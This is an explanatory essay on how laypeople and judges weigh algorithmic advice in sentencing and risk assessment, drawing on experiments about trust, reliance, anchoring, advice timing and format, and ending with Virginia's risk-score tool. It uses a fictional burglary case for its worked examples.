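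A mean weight of 0.5 could come from people who all moved halfway towards the advice, or from a group in which half ignored it and half adopted it outright. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore separates how often people change their answer from how far they move when they do. In three of its four tasks, people changed their answers more often after AI advice than after human advice, but in the fourth, which involved recognising sarcasm, they responded more to human advice. If half of a court's judges adopt the software's figure and the other half ignore it, a defendant's sentence depends on which judge hears the case, even though the average weight looks moderate.

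### How much weight advice deserves

The participant's weight of 0.5 doesn't show whether the advice helped her. If the court in the burglary case had imposed 36 months, moving from 24 to 30 would have cut her error from 12 months to 6. If it had imposed 20, the same move would have raised her error from 4 months to 10. The move reduces her error if the actual sentence was longer than 27 months, the midpoint of her two estimates, and increases it if the sentence was shorter.

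Over many cases, the best weight depends on how accurate the person and the system are. Suppose that her own estimates typically miss the court's sentence by 12 months, those of an accurate system by 6, and those of an inaccurate system by 24. "Typically" here refers to the root mean square error: square the errors, average them and take the square root. Suppose also that nobody's errors lean high or low on average, and that hers are unrelated to the system's. If she gives the advice the same weight *w* in every case, her typical error becomes

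√[ (1 − *w*)² × 12² + *w*² × *s*² ]

where *s* is the system's typical error.

| Weight of advice | Her typical error with the accurate system (months) | Her typical error with the inaccurate system (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.2 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 24.0 |

With these numbers, the best weight to put on the advice is 0.8 for the accurate system and 0.2 for the inaccurate one. Her errors and the system's partly cancel out, so a weight of 0.8 works better than fully adopting the accurate system's estimate, and even the inaccurate system is worth a little weight. If she always moved halfway toward the advice, her error would fall by nearly half with the accurate system, but with the inaccurate one it would be larger than if she had received no advice.

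In practice, her errors and the system's will probably be correlated, because both estimates are based on the same file and may leave out the same facts. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight on advice rises to 1 for the accurate system and falls to 0 for the inaccurate one, which means she would do best to adopt the accurate system's estimate unchanged and ignore the other's.

In the table, the right answer is the sentence the court actually gave. That standard suits a lawyer advising a client on a plea offer, but not a judge deciding what sentence the burglar deserves.

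### Accurate and inaccurate advice over 20 cases

The Eindhoven team published its first experiment as *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023). Participants estimated jail time for 20 criminal cases with AI advice. The researchers varied the accuracy of the advice (high or low) and the style of its explanation (human-like or not), which made four versions of the experiment. Each participant saw only one version, so the researchers measured the effect of accuracy by comparing different people, not by changing the system's accuracy for the same person.

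People trusted the high-accuracy system significantly more, and their trust in it grew over the 20 cases. Reliance did not decline over the same cases. The 2023 paper uses the terms "subjective trust" for trust and "behavioral trust" for reliance.

The team's follow-up journal article, *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), covers the same two-by-two design and adds a replication. In each case, participants gave one estimate without the advice and another with it, and both are needed to calculate weight of advice. Trust and reliance were both significantly higher when the system was accurate. Kahr and colleagues report that the replication gave comparable results, so the main findings are unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. But because the same team repeated the same task, the replication can't show whether the findings hold for other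 tasks or in court.

Encouragingly, people relied more on the better system, so they were responding to the quality of the advice and not just to a confident tone or polished screen. But a statistically significant difference, one that chance alone would rarely produce, can still be small. Suppose participants gave the accurate system a weight of 0.6 and the inaccurate one 0.5. With enough participants, that difference would be significant. Under the table's assumptions, though, they would be under-relying on the accurate system, where the best weight is 0.8, and relying on the inaccurate one so heavily that they would have done better without it. To judge whether people relied on a system the right amount, an evaluator needs the weights themselves and the errors of both the person and the system.

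Whether steady reliance is a good sign also depends on the system's accuracy. A designer would hope for it with an accurate system, but people should discount an inaccurate system's advice more as evidence against it builds up. If they relied on that advice as much in the twentieth case as in the first, they would have stopped learning, unless they had discounted it enough from the start.

The style of explanation mattered less than accuracy. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, but they raised it when the system was accurate. The journal article reports the same pattern for reliance. This is safer than the reverse, where explanations would lead people to follow bad advice, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The low-accuracy advice in an experiment may be wrong often enough for people to notice regardless of the explanation. A commercial system that is accurate overall can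 still be wrong about most arsons, and a human-like explanation could increase reliance on it in those cases too.

### How trust and reliance affect each other

A judge who uses a tool every week brings her past experience of it to each new case. Kahr and colleagues tested whether participants' trust and reliance in earlier rounds explained their trust and reliance in later ones. A participant's trust in one case correlated with her trust in later cases, as did her cumulative trust over all earlier rounds. Earlier trust also affected later reliance, and earlier reliance affected later trust.

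Trust could lead to reliance, since people who think an adviser is good have a reason to move towards its advice. Less obviously, reliance could also lead to trust. A person who has followed the advice several times without visible harm may conclude that the adviser is sound. She may also want her beliefs to fit what she has already done. These two explanations have different implications for a court, because only the first depends on how well the advice turned out.

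These links between rounds are weaker evidence about causes than the effect of accuracy is, because the researchers controlled who received accurate advice but not how much each participant trusted it. A generally trusting person will report high trust in both case 3 and case 12, even if nothing in case 3 affected her. To show that one round influences the next, an analysis has to separate stable differences between people from changes within each person.

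Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, also found evidence that trust affects how well people use advice. They studied laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Participants were more likely to under-rely on the AI assistant's advice when their trust was low and to over-rely on it when their trust was high. When the assistant gave reasons for its advice at moments of low trust and reasons against it at moments of high trust, inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38 percent. So a person's current level of trust helps predict which mistake she will make next.

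The effect of reliance on trust could be a bigger problem in court than in the laboratory, because a judge has no independent sentence to compare with the advice. An experimenter can use a sentence that another court imposed earlier, but a judge who receives a jail-time estimate imposes the sentence herself. If she would have given 24 months, sees an estimate of 36 and settles on 30, the system's error in the court's records is 6 months. It would have been 12 if she had kept to 24. In general, the recorded error is the original gap multiplied by (1 − weight of advice), for any weight between 0 and 1, so at a weight of 1 it is zero however bad the estimate was. The more the judge relies on the system, the more accurate it looks and the more reason she seems to have to trust it.

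A court can check the AI's jail-time estimates against decisions the advice did not influence, using either the judgements judges made before seeing the advice, if it records them, or sentences from judges who never saw it.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

In the Eindhoven experiments, trust and reliance often did not change together, so a court that measures one may not be able to infer the other. With accurate advice, trust rose over the 20 cases, but the papers report only that reliance did not decline. Kahr's doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which combines these experiments with later work, concludes that trust and reliance are related but change differently over time.

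Trust concerns the adviser in general, while reliance also depends on the case and on how much the person already knows. Someone who has no idea what sentences burglars usually get might move her estimate most of the way to the adviser's figure of 36 even if she distrusts the adviser, because even a doubtful figure is better than her own guess. Experience can then raise her trust without changing her reliance.

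The measures add to the gap. As participants learn from the advice what courts tend to impose, their initial estimates may move closer to the system's. When the two estimates are close, a revision of a month or two can greatly change the weight of advice. Participants would also be using the system more, because its past estimates would be shaping their first guesses, but a measure based on the change within each case can't detect that.

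A court that monitors a tool through records of decisions may also want to survey its judges. If judges lose trust in the tool but keep relying on it, they may be following figures they no longer believe, and the court would want to know why.

### One error, early or late

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, tested how people react when an otherwise good system is badly wrong. They had 208 participants evaluate 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing algorithmic advice. The system made an error early in the sequence for some participants and late for others.

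Trust dropped significantly after the error in both groups, then recovered quickly. Reliance dropped significantly only when the error came early, and it also recovered. People who saw the late error reported less trust in the system but did not significantly reduce their use of it. The researchers suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well and that this makes them more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

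To show that the groups differ, a test must find that one drop is significantly larger than the other. It is not enough that the drop is significant in one group and not in the other. With 208 people in total, or about 104 per group if the split was even, a real but modest drop after a late error could fall just short of significance.

A student study published by the Berlin University Alliance found the opposite for trust, which was higher when the error came early. It found no difference in weight of advice. Its account suggests that most participants may not have noticed the errors. The timing of the measurement may also matter, because by the time people answer a questionnaire at the end of a session, those who saw an early error have had many good cases in which to regain trust, while those who saw a late one have had hardly any.

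Reacting more strongly to an early error may also be sensible. Suppose a person starts with no opinion about the system and estimates its success rate with a standard rule from probability theory, dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of cases plus two. If the system gets two cases right and the third wrong, her estimate falls from 3/4 to 3/5, or 15 percentage points. If it gets ten right and the eleventh wrong, her estimate falls from 11/12 to 11/13, or about 7 points. The late error lowers her estimate about half as much because she already has far more evidence that the system is good.

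After 14 cases with a single error, though, she should arrive at the same figure, 14/16, no matter when the error happened. A lasting effect of timing would therefore be a sign of poor calibration, but a larger drop straight after an early error would not. Kahr's dissertation reports that some initial experiences anchor people's behaviour and lead to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. When a court introduces a tool, a few unrepresentative cases in the first week could therefore affect how judges use it for some time afterwards.

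### What recovery shows about calibration

Sometimes people are right to start relying on a system again after it makes a mistake. If the system is usually right and the mistake is isolated, people who abandon it lose good advice in later cases. In the error-timing study, the mistake was incidental and the system performed well overall, so returning to it made sense.

The same recovery of trust would be a mistake if the error had revealed a lasting weakness. Suppose the system in the burglary court was trained before the legislature raised the maximum sentence for arson. In the first arson case after the change, its estimate is 40 months too low. Burglary cases follow, the estimates are good again, and the judge's trust recovers. In the next arson case, the system makes the same error, and she relies on it as much as before because her trust depends on how recently it was wrong, when it should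 depend on which kinds of cases it gets wrong.

The dissertation's participants became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, but it cautions that the resulting recovery of trust "may not always be appropriate". The University of Zurich's summary, *Patricia Kahr receives her Doctorate!*, says that familiarity may help people recover from errors but also risks "uncritical compliance with AI".

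Good calibration means relying more on advice that is right than on advice that is wrong, and neither a trust curve nor an average weight of advice can measure that. For example, two participants might each see ten estimates, all 12 months away from their initial judgements. The advice is exactly right in eight cases, and the participant's initial judgement is exactly right in the other two. One participant moves 60 percent of the way towards the advice every time. The other moves 75 percent of the way in the eight cases where the advice is right and ignores it in the other two. Both have an average weight of advice of 0.6, and both were wrong by 9.6 months on average before seeing the advice. Afterwards, the first is wrong by 5.3 months on average and the second by 2.4.

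Both participants benefited from the advice, and both could lose trust in it after the first bad case and regain it in the same pattern. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to separate the cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong, then calculate the weight each participant gave the advice in each group.

To rely on advice selectively, people also need a cue, visible when they decide, that the estimate may be wrong. In the arson example, the cue is the offence itself, and a warning that the system's data predate the new law would be enough for people to recognise it. In other cases, the cue is a fact the system never received, such as the return of the jewellery. Without a cue, people can do no better than give the advice the same weight in every case. A participant who follows a wrong estimate that looked exactly like the right ones has therefore not necessarily shown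 poor judgement.

### From the experiments to a courtroom

The Eindhoven team used a simulated AI, so they could control how accurate its advice was and when it was wrong. This meant they could attribute the difference in trust to accuracy. But the simulated errors may not resemble those of a real system, which tend to concentrate in rare offences, unusual facts and recently changed law. It is easier to learn to discount a system that is inaccurate in all kinds of cases than to learn which kinds it handles badly.

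The participants also knew less about sentences than judges do. Even mediocre advice can improve the estimates of a person without legal training, but an experienced judge already has a sense of typical sentences. If her typical error in predicting sentences is 6 months, the same as the accurate system's, the best weight under the table's assumptions is 0.5 rather than 0.8, so a layperson's weight would be too high for her. Judges may still rely on advice as much as laypeople do, because a busy judge may have other reasons to accept a figure. A later section covers what judges did with real risk scores.

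Laypeople in online studies can behave differently from judges in court. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), which concerned risk scores rather than jail-time estimates, laypeople predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. They assessed most cases in less than 10 seconds, and they often predicted rearrest even when they put its likelihood well below 50 percent. They did not anchor on the algorithm's predictions. Judges' actual decisions, by contrast, depended partly on factors unrelated to the likelihood of rearrest. An evaluator should therefore check how long participants spent on each case before applying any online experiment to a courtroom.

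Research on laypeople has some direct uses because they help decide sentences in some countries. In Japan, citizens do this alongside professional judges in serious criminal trials. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) ran two online experiments with Japanese participants to study whether jurors defer more to human judges or to AI, especially in cases with mitigating circumstances. These experiments still differ from a real trial, because participants sat at a computer without a judge or defendant present.

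The estimates in the Eindhoven experiments didn't send anyone to prison. A judge has to give reasons for her sentence, may face an appeal and has seen the person she is sentencing. This could make her more cautious about a computer's figure, or it could push her towards it if a sentence close to that figure seems easier to defend. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because their participants weren't in a judge's position.

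Judges also see similar cases further apart than participants do. A participant who sees an error and then several good estimates in one sitting can easily remember them all, whereas weeks may pass between a judge's arson cases. Kahr's dissertation includes two longer studies, neither about law. In one, participants planned deliveries with AI advice in four sessions over two weeks. In the other, she interviewed logistics professionals who had worked with an AI planning tool for several years. Performance remained a key factor in how trust and reliance developed, but social and ethical considerations also mattered, and these are likely to matter more in a criminal court than in delivery planning.

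Judges also never get the kind of feedback on their sentences that participants can get in an experiment. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants who got feedback after every round of the experiment ranked their advisers by how informative the advice was, while those without feedback showed a very different pattern.

The experiments differ most from sentencing in the task they set. A participant who estimates jail time is making a prediction, and if she believes the system predicts better than she does, she should move her estimate towards its estimate. A judge could fully accept the system's prediction that most of her colleagues would give a burglar 36 months, and still impose the 24 she had planned because he returned the jewellery and apologised. Her weight of advice would be 0, even though the advice had completely changed her belief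 about what other judges would impose. A court that pilots such a tool could measure the two separately by asking each judge, before and after the advice, what sentence she thinks other judges would impose and what sentence she would impose herself.

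## Choosing when and how the decision-maker sees the advice

A jail-time system can show the judge its estimate as soon as she opens the file, or only after she has entered a sentence of her own. The designer also has to decide whether the judge gets advice in every case, whether the advice appears as a number, a range or a category, and how the screen describes its source. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but mainly on laypeople who predicted reoffending or judged guilt; few of the experiments involved sentencing, and even fewer involved judges.

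### Before or after an initial judgement

Anchoring is the main reason to have the judge decide before seeing the advice. A person who has just seen a number tends to start from it and often adjusts too little. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) tested this on experienced legal professionals, who chose a sentence after receiving a sentencing demand. In one study the demand came from an irrelevant source, in another the participants knew it had been picked at random, and in a third they threw dice to set it. Their sentences moved towards the demand in all three studies. In other experiments, a number in a journalist's question had the same effect on legal experts.

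Any movement towards a throw of the dice is a mistake, because the throw carries no information about the crime. A judge may be right to move towards a jail-time estimate, which does carry information. But if she moves from 24 months to 30 after seeing an estimate of 36, it could be partly because she has learned something about the going rate and partly because she has 36 in mind, and she has no way to separate the two. A note on the screen that the estimate is unreliable may not help her either, since the professionals in the dice experiments knew the number was random and still moved towards it.

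Public agencies often show the software's assessment first and ask an official to confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, which rates the reoffending risk of prisoners in Catalonia. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement suggests anchoring, but the officials might have reached the same ratings without the software. To isolate the effect of when people see the assessment, the researchers ran two online experiments in which laypeople judged guilt rather than bail or sentence.

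In the first, 150 people from Spain read about a homicide, a threat and a trespass. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half the participants saw this rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating off the screen. The other half gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the rating.

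| Share of participants who were correct (%) | Saw the AI's rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 36.8 | 66.2 |
| Answer with the wrong rating on the screen | 34.2 | 43.2 |
| Own judgement in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2 | 35.1 |

The top row compares wrong advice with no advice, because the people who judged first had not yet seen the rating. Their higher accuracy in that row therefore doesn't settle whether judging first is better. Once they had seen the wrong rating, the share who were correct fell from 66.2 to 43.2 percent, and the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

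Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong rating. More people wrongly chose "medium", the third option. By subtraction, they were 32 of the 74 who judged first and 35 of the 76 who saw the rating first. The wrong advice mostly made people less sure of a correct answer and seldom reversed it. A similar effect at sentencing would be a judge who has good reasons for 24 months, sees an estimate of 36 and settles on 30.

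The second experiment tested 260 Spanish speakers on nine clearer cases, using a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the rating put the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, compared with 18.1 among those who had not. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the average was 70.8 with the rating and 79.8 without it. Wrong ratings therefore shifted judgements by about ten points, even though the witness statements left little room for doubt. Correct ratings made no significant difference, perhaps because the cases were already easy to judge.

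Judging first again failed to protect people's later answers from wrong ratings. When the ratings on the screen were wrong, 31.3 percent of the people who had judged first got all three cases right, compared with 29.5 percent of those who had not. Agudo and colleagues conclude that people should decide first and that the AI should then give a second opinion, warning of possible human error, with another person or a committee resolving disagreements.

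In other studies, people did better when they made their own judgement before seeing the advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), laypeople predicted pretrial risk most accurately when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and could then revise their own. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, and those who answered before seeing an AI's wrong suggestion did better than those who saw it first. Judging first probably helps in some tasks, but a court shouldn't count on it to cancel out bad advice. Its surest benefit is a record of the judge's initial judgement. The drawbacks are that it adds a step to the judge's work and that, having entered her own number, she may defend it against an estimate that deserves more weight.

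### In every case or only some

A person who gets advice in every case also gets it when her own prediction is better than the algorithm's. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalyzed the predictions from Green and Chen's experiment. In 36 percent of them, the person's initial prediction was strictly more accurate than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases, it became less accurate after she saw the algorithm's.

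Their remedy is a second model, an advising policy, that decides when to show the algorithm's prediction. The person first reads a description of the defendant and predicts how likely he is to break the terms of pretrial release. The risk algorithm makes its own prediction. The policy then uses the description and both predictions to estimate whether the algorithm's is closer to the truth. If so, the person sees the algorithm's prediction and may revise her own. Otherwise, her initial prediction stands. The researchers trained the policy on 6,250 predictions by 250 people about defendants whose later conduct was on record, labeling each one by whether the algorithm had been more accurate than the person.

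They tested it on 1,096 online workers, who each assessed 50 defendants. In the table, the average error is the average distance in percentage points between the prediction and the outcome, which counts as 100 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. "Wrongly high" is the share of defendants who kept to the terms but got a prediction above 30 percent. "Wrongly low" is the share who broke the terms but got 30 percent or less.

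| When people saw the advice | Average error | Wrongly high (%) | Wrongly low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.0 | 52.6 | 36.3 |
| In every case, after an initial prediction | 42.2 | 38.0 | 41.8 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 42.2 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| When the policy expected it to help | 37.8 | 22.9 | 51.4 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 34.7 | 19.6 | 37.5 |

The last row uses hindsight, so it shows the best a perfect policy could do. The trained policy showed advice in 37 percent of predictions and was right about whether to show it in 74.1 percent. People who got advice under this policy made smaller errors than people who got advice every time. Randomly timed advice brought no such gain, so the improvement came from choosing the right cases, not from showing advice less often.

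Whether a court would prefer selective advice depends on which errors it considers worse. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants would break the terms. With constant advice, people would wrongly rate about 27 of the other 70 as high-risk and miss about 13 of the 30. With selective advice, they would wrongly rate 16 as high-risk and miss 15. Fewer harmless people would face detention, but more violations would be missed.

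Participants also responded much more strongly to advice they saw less often. They moved about a third of the way towards it when it came every time and about four-fifths of the way when the policy chose when to show it. Part of that difference could be because the selected advice is better. But when advice appeared at random, people who happened to see less of it also followed it more, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. If this effect holds in court, a wrong piece of advice will do more harm when advice is occasional than when it comes every time.

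People who received constant advice also gradually learned to imitate the algorithm, which never predicted a risk of zero. People without advice predicted zero 10.5 percent of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than their average. People who saw the algorithm's figure every time almost stopped predicting zero, while people with selective advice kept doing it. A judge who sees an estimate in every burglary case might similarly give up a form of leniency she had been using well.

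The method can't be applied directly to sentencing, because the policy learned from cases with a known right answer, and a judge's sentence has none. A policy that treated past sentences as correct would target its advice at the judges who depart from those sentences.

### An alert for unusual sentences

An alert does that openly and needs no second model. The judge enters a proposed sentence, and the system responds only if the sentence falls outside the error range for similar cases. This comes close to the second opinion that Agudo and colleagues recommend. None of these experiments tested such an alert on sentences, so they support it only indirectly.

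The range determines how often the alert appears. If judges sentence as they did in the past, a well-calibrated 90 percent range will trigger it for about one sentence in ten, or 60 times a year in a court that passes 600 sentences. A 75 percent range would trigger it 150 times. An inaccurate range can trigger it too often. In the earlier example, the ranges contained only a third of the arson sentences, so the other two-thirds would set off an alert, and judges would soon learn to dismiss the alerts.

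An alert also misses mistakes that leave the sentence within the expected range. A sentence of 24 months for the burglary would pass, since the range runs from 22 to 50, even if the judge had not considered the returned jewellery. She might take the absence of an alert as approval. A judge who wanted 20 months could type 22 to avoid the alert, so the court should keep the first figure she enters. The court can limit the message to whether the sentence is unusually low or high. If the message also gives the estimate of 36, it supplies a new anchor when the judge is least sure of herself.

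### A number, a range or a category

Nobody seems to have published a sentencing experiment that shows the same estimate to some people as a number, to others as a range and to others as a category, so for now the choice of format rests on reasoning. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that earlier studies mostly varied whether people saw an algorithm's output or how prominent it was. It describes a field experiment in selective college admissions that varies which of two equally defensible outputs a reviewer sees, while the reviewer, the institution and the application stay the same. A court could copy this design by randomly assigning formats to comparable cases.

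A single estimate, such as "36 months", is easy to read and to compare with a sentence, but it hides the likely error and gives everyone who sees it the same anchor. A range of 22 to 50 months shows the error, and a judge considering 24 months can see that her sentence would not be unusual. But the range gives her two numbers to anchor on, and a prosecutor may quote 50 while the defence quotes 22. She may also mistake it for the legal range and believe that she can't go below 22 months.

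A category such as "medium" avoids an exact figure, but its boundaries can separate nearly identical estimates. If "medium" ends at 42 months, estimates of 26 and 42 months get the same label, while 42 and 43 get different ones, even though a one-month difference is far smaller than the system's usual error. The judge may also read "medium" as an opinion about how serious the case is rather than a prediction. For a jail-time estimate, the range seems the best of the three, provided that the screen shows what the range counts and how often it is wrong.

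Format also affects what an evaluator can measure. If the advice is a single number, the evaluator can calculate its weight from the judge's estimates before and after seeing it. If the advice is a range, the evaluator has to choose a reference point, such as the middle, or count how many judges move inside the range after seeing it. A yes-or-no answer hides most changes in a judge's estimate. Someone who lowers her estimate of a defendant's risk from 80 percent to 55 percent still answers "yes, he will reoffend".

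Giving judges more detail about a risk score doesn't necessarily help them. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes how eight judges responded to counterfactual explanations for the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for bail hearings. These explanations describe how the score would have differed if some fact about the defendant had been different. The judges were confused at first. After extra training, four of them could summarise what the explanations meant, but their decisions did not change. The study was small, and the judges already had experience with the tool. Their reaction still makes sense, because a judge has to sentence or release the actual defendant rather than a hypothetical one with a cleaner record.

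### Feedback and incentives

If people ignore good advice, a designer might try to show them how good it is or give them a stake in being right. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) tested both approaches in a bail setting in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*. The participants were American laypeople, most of whom reported having served on a jury. For each of 50 real cases from Florida, they predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, saw a program's prediction and answered again. They knew the program was right 68 percent of the time.

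In the first study, 103 people changed only 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 percent, partly because they had already agreed with the program in 72 percent of cases. When they disagreed, they switched to its answer just under a quarter of the time. Their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, still well below the program's.

The researchers report that advice to predict no reoffending had the stronger effect, but this may be because people had more chances to follow it. Participants initially disagreed 1,149 times with a prediction that the defendant would not reoffend, but only 309 times with a prediction that he would. After the advice, disagreement fell by 18 percent where the program predicted no reoffending and by 26 percent where it predicted reoffending, which suggests that people who disagreed gave way more readily to the harsher advice.

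They also departed from the program more often when the COMPAS risk score was near the middle of its scale, although they never saw that score. They may have sensed from the facts that these cases were uncertain. This is mildly reassuring for a court that shows a single number, but it doesn't help people catch errors that the facts don't reveal.

In the second study, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. Neither this feedback nor a run of mostly good advice at the start made them more likely to follow the advice. But each version of the study had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

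The third study added financial incentives, again with 20 people per version. Participants who gained 20 pence for each correct prediction and lost 20 for each wrong one followed the advice no more than unpaid participants did. Larger penalties for one type of error changed what people predicted before they saw any advice, but not how they used it. A bonus of 10 pence for agreeing with the program, whether or not the prediction was correct, roughly doubled the rate at which participants changed their predictions. When they also lost 50 pence for wrongly departing from the advice, accuracy reached 64.5 percent. When they instead earned 50 pence for rightly departing from it, accuracy was 61.3 percent, about the same as with no payment.

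Courts can create a pressure similar to per-case pay, even though they don't pay judges that way. If a judge has to write a paragraph only when she departs from the estimate, following it takes less work. That rule, or ranking judges by override rate, would increase reliance on the estimate whether or not it is any good. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* raises a related concern that judges who are told to follow a tool's recommendation may rely on it too heavily, even if they know the instruction isn't binding. Asking for a short reason in every case, whether or not the judge follows the advice, would remove the difference in effort.

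### Whether the advice comes from an AI or a person

Some designers worry that judges will reject a figure because a machine produced it, while others worry that judges will defer to it for that reason. In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) suggest that people follow an AI adviser even though they disapprove of it. They gave 196 laypeople two difficult cases, one about parole and one about an insanity plea. Participants rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument attributed to either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and then rated their support again. The arguments were the same under both labels.

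In the parole case, an argument for release raised support for it by 5.1 points and an argument against lowered it by 8.9, with no detectable difference between the AI and the human adviser. Average approval was lower for the AI than for the human, at 54 against 62, though the gap fell just short of statistical significance. In the insanity case, approval was 49 for the AI and 59 for the human, a significant difference. People's approval of the adviser did not predict how much the advice changed their view. A second study gave 211 people opposing arguments from both advisers at once and found the same pattern. The gap in trust was largest for moral qualities such as sincerity and much smaller for perceived competence.

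In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked Japanese laypeople whether someone who had killed should get prison or a suspended sentence. Participants read about a case, such as a wife who killed the husband who regularly beat her. They were told that a judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, or the reverse, and then rated their own preference from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison). Switching the two recommendations made no significant difference to the ratings. Mitigating facts had a large effect, and in the first experiment the average rating was 3.4 with them and 5.2 without.

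This doesn't prove that people follow an AI as readily as a judge. The two advisers always disagreed, so following both equally would produce the same overall result as ignoring both. A comparison group that received no advice could have separated these explanations, but the experiments didn't include one. The researchers also excluded more than half of the participants for failing attention checks, which left 787 people in one experiment and 860 in the other.

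Professionals show a similar gap between what they say and what they do. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in jobs such as lawyer, paralegal or police officer. Fewer than 3 percent were judges. In one experiment, participants estimated the chance that a defendant would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a forecast attributed to either a survey of 286 people like themselves, an experienced judge or an algorithm, and could revise their estimate. The forecast was the same whatever its source.

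Most respondents gave more weight to their own view than to any adviser's. They gave the judge's advice about 12 percent more weight than the survey's, and the algorithm's about 6 percent more than the judge's. The difference between the algorithm and the judge was not significant when measured by how far the final forecast was from the advice. One respondent adopted the algorithm's forecasts completely, but wrote that algorithms are not very reliable for human behaviour.

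The description of the algorithm included "a statistical analysis of thousands of past defendant records", while the judge's included ten years of experience, so the comparison is not purely between AI and people. The researchers also ignored direction when they calculated the weight of advice, so a respondent who moved away from a forecast counts as having partly followed it.

In a separate experiment on sentence lengths, the professionals used an algorithm's advice about as much as a judge's, but they relied most on prosecutors and an experienced probation officer. An AI adviser may therefore have less influence on a sentence than on a risk forecast, where professionals already expect software to help. Across these experiments, labelling the adviser "AI" changed people's opinions of it more than their decisions. A court can't assume that judges who say they are sceptical of AI will protect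 defendants from a bad estimate, and it would gain little by hiding that the estimate came from AI.

### The burglary case on two screens

This example illustrates how the choice of screen might affect the fictional burglary case. The judge's reactions are invented.

One screen shows the judge an estimate of 36 months as soon as she opens the file. She reads about the burglary with that number in mind, takes off some time for the returned jewellery and the apology, and settles on 31 months. Each deduction is reasonable, but she started from the system's number. She may also have counted the guilty plea twice, because the estimate already includes a reduction for it and the screen doesn't show this.

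The other screen is blank until she enters a sentence. She reads the file, hears both sides and types 24 months. The screen then shows a range of 22 to 50 months, with a note that the range should contain the sentence in about nine out of ten similar cases. It lists the guilty plea and the earlier theft as facts included in the estimate, and shows that the system has no information about returned goods. She keeps 24 months because it is inside the range and the estimate leaves out the returned goods, which influenced her decision. If she had typed 20, the screen would have prompted her for a reason.

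If she had lost track of what burglars usually get, though, the range of 22 to 50 months would not have corrected her, because 24 is inside it. The single figure of 36 would have moved her closer to the usual term. The range also doesn't remove the anchor entirely, since anyone can work out that its midpoint is 36. But the court now has a record that she chose 24 months both before and after seeing the advice, whereas with the other screen it has only her final figure of 31.

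## What judges did when risk scores entered sentencing

Virginia has given its sentencing judges risk scores from an algorithm since 2002. It has also recorded almost every felony sentence since 1995, so researchers can compare sentencing before and after the scores were introduced. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019; revised 2024) found that judges used the scores, but that the scores reduced neither imprisonment nor reoffending. A later study led by Tulane University reports that they reduced both.

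### How the Virginia tool works

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required prisoners to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. The longer terms meant the state needed more prison beds. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article on risk assessment in sentencing, the state turned to risk scores to offset the cost by imprisoning fewer nonviolent offenders. It aimed to identify the lowest-risk 25 percent of drug and property offenders bound for jail or prison and give them some other punishment. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, which runs the state's guidelines, piloted a tool in six judicial circuits and launched a revised version statewide on 1 July 2002.

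The tool is a points checklist. The Commission sampled 1,500 nonviolent offenders, identified which recorded facts were associated with a new felony conviction within three years, and gave each fact a whole number of points. The facts include the type of offence, age, gender, employment, marital status, recent arrests and earlier time in custody. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier terms in adult custody add 9. The Commission set the cutoff so that the lowest-scoring quarter fell below it, and raised it by three points in 2004.

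A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the form after a conviction for a drug offence, larceny or fraud, if the guidelines recommend jail or prison and the person has no violent conviction. Burglary doesn't qualify, so the man in the fictional case would get a score only if the prosecutor had settled for larceny. He would start with 13 points because he is 22, and returning the jewellery would not reduce his score.

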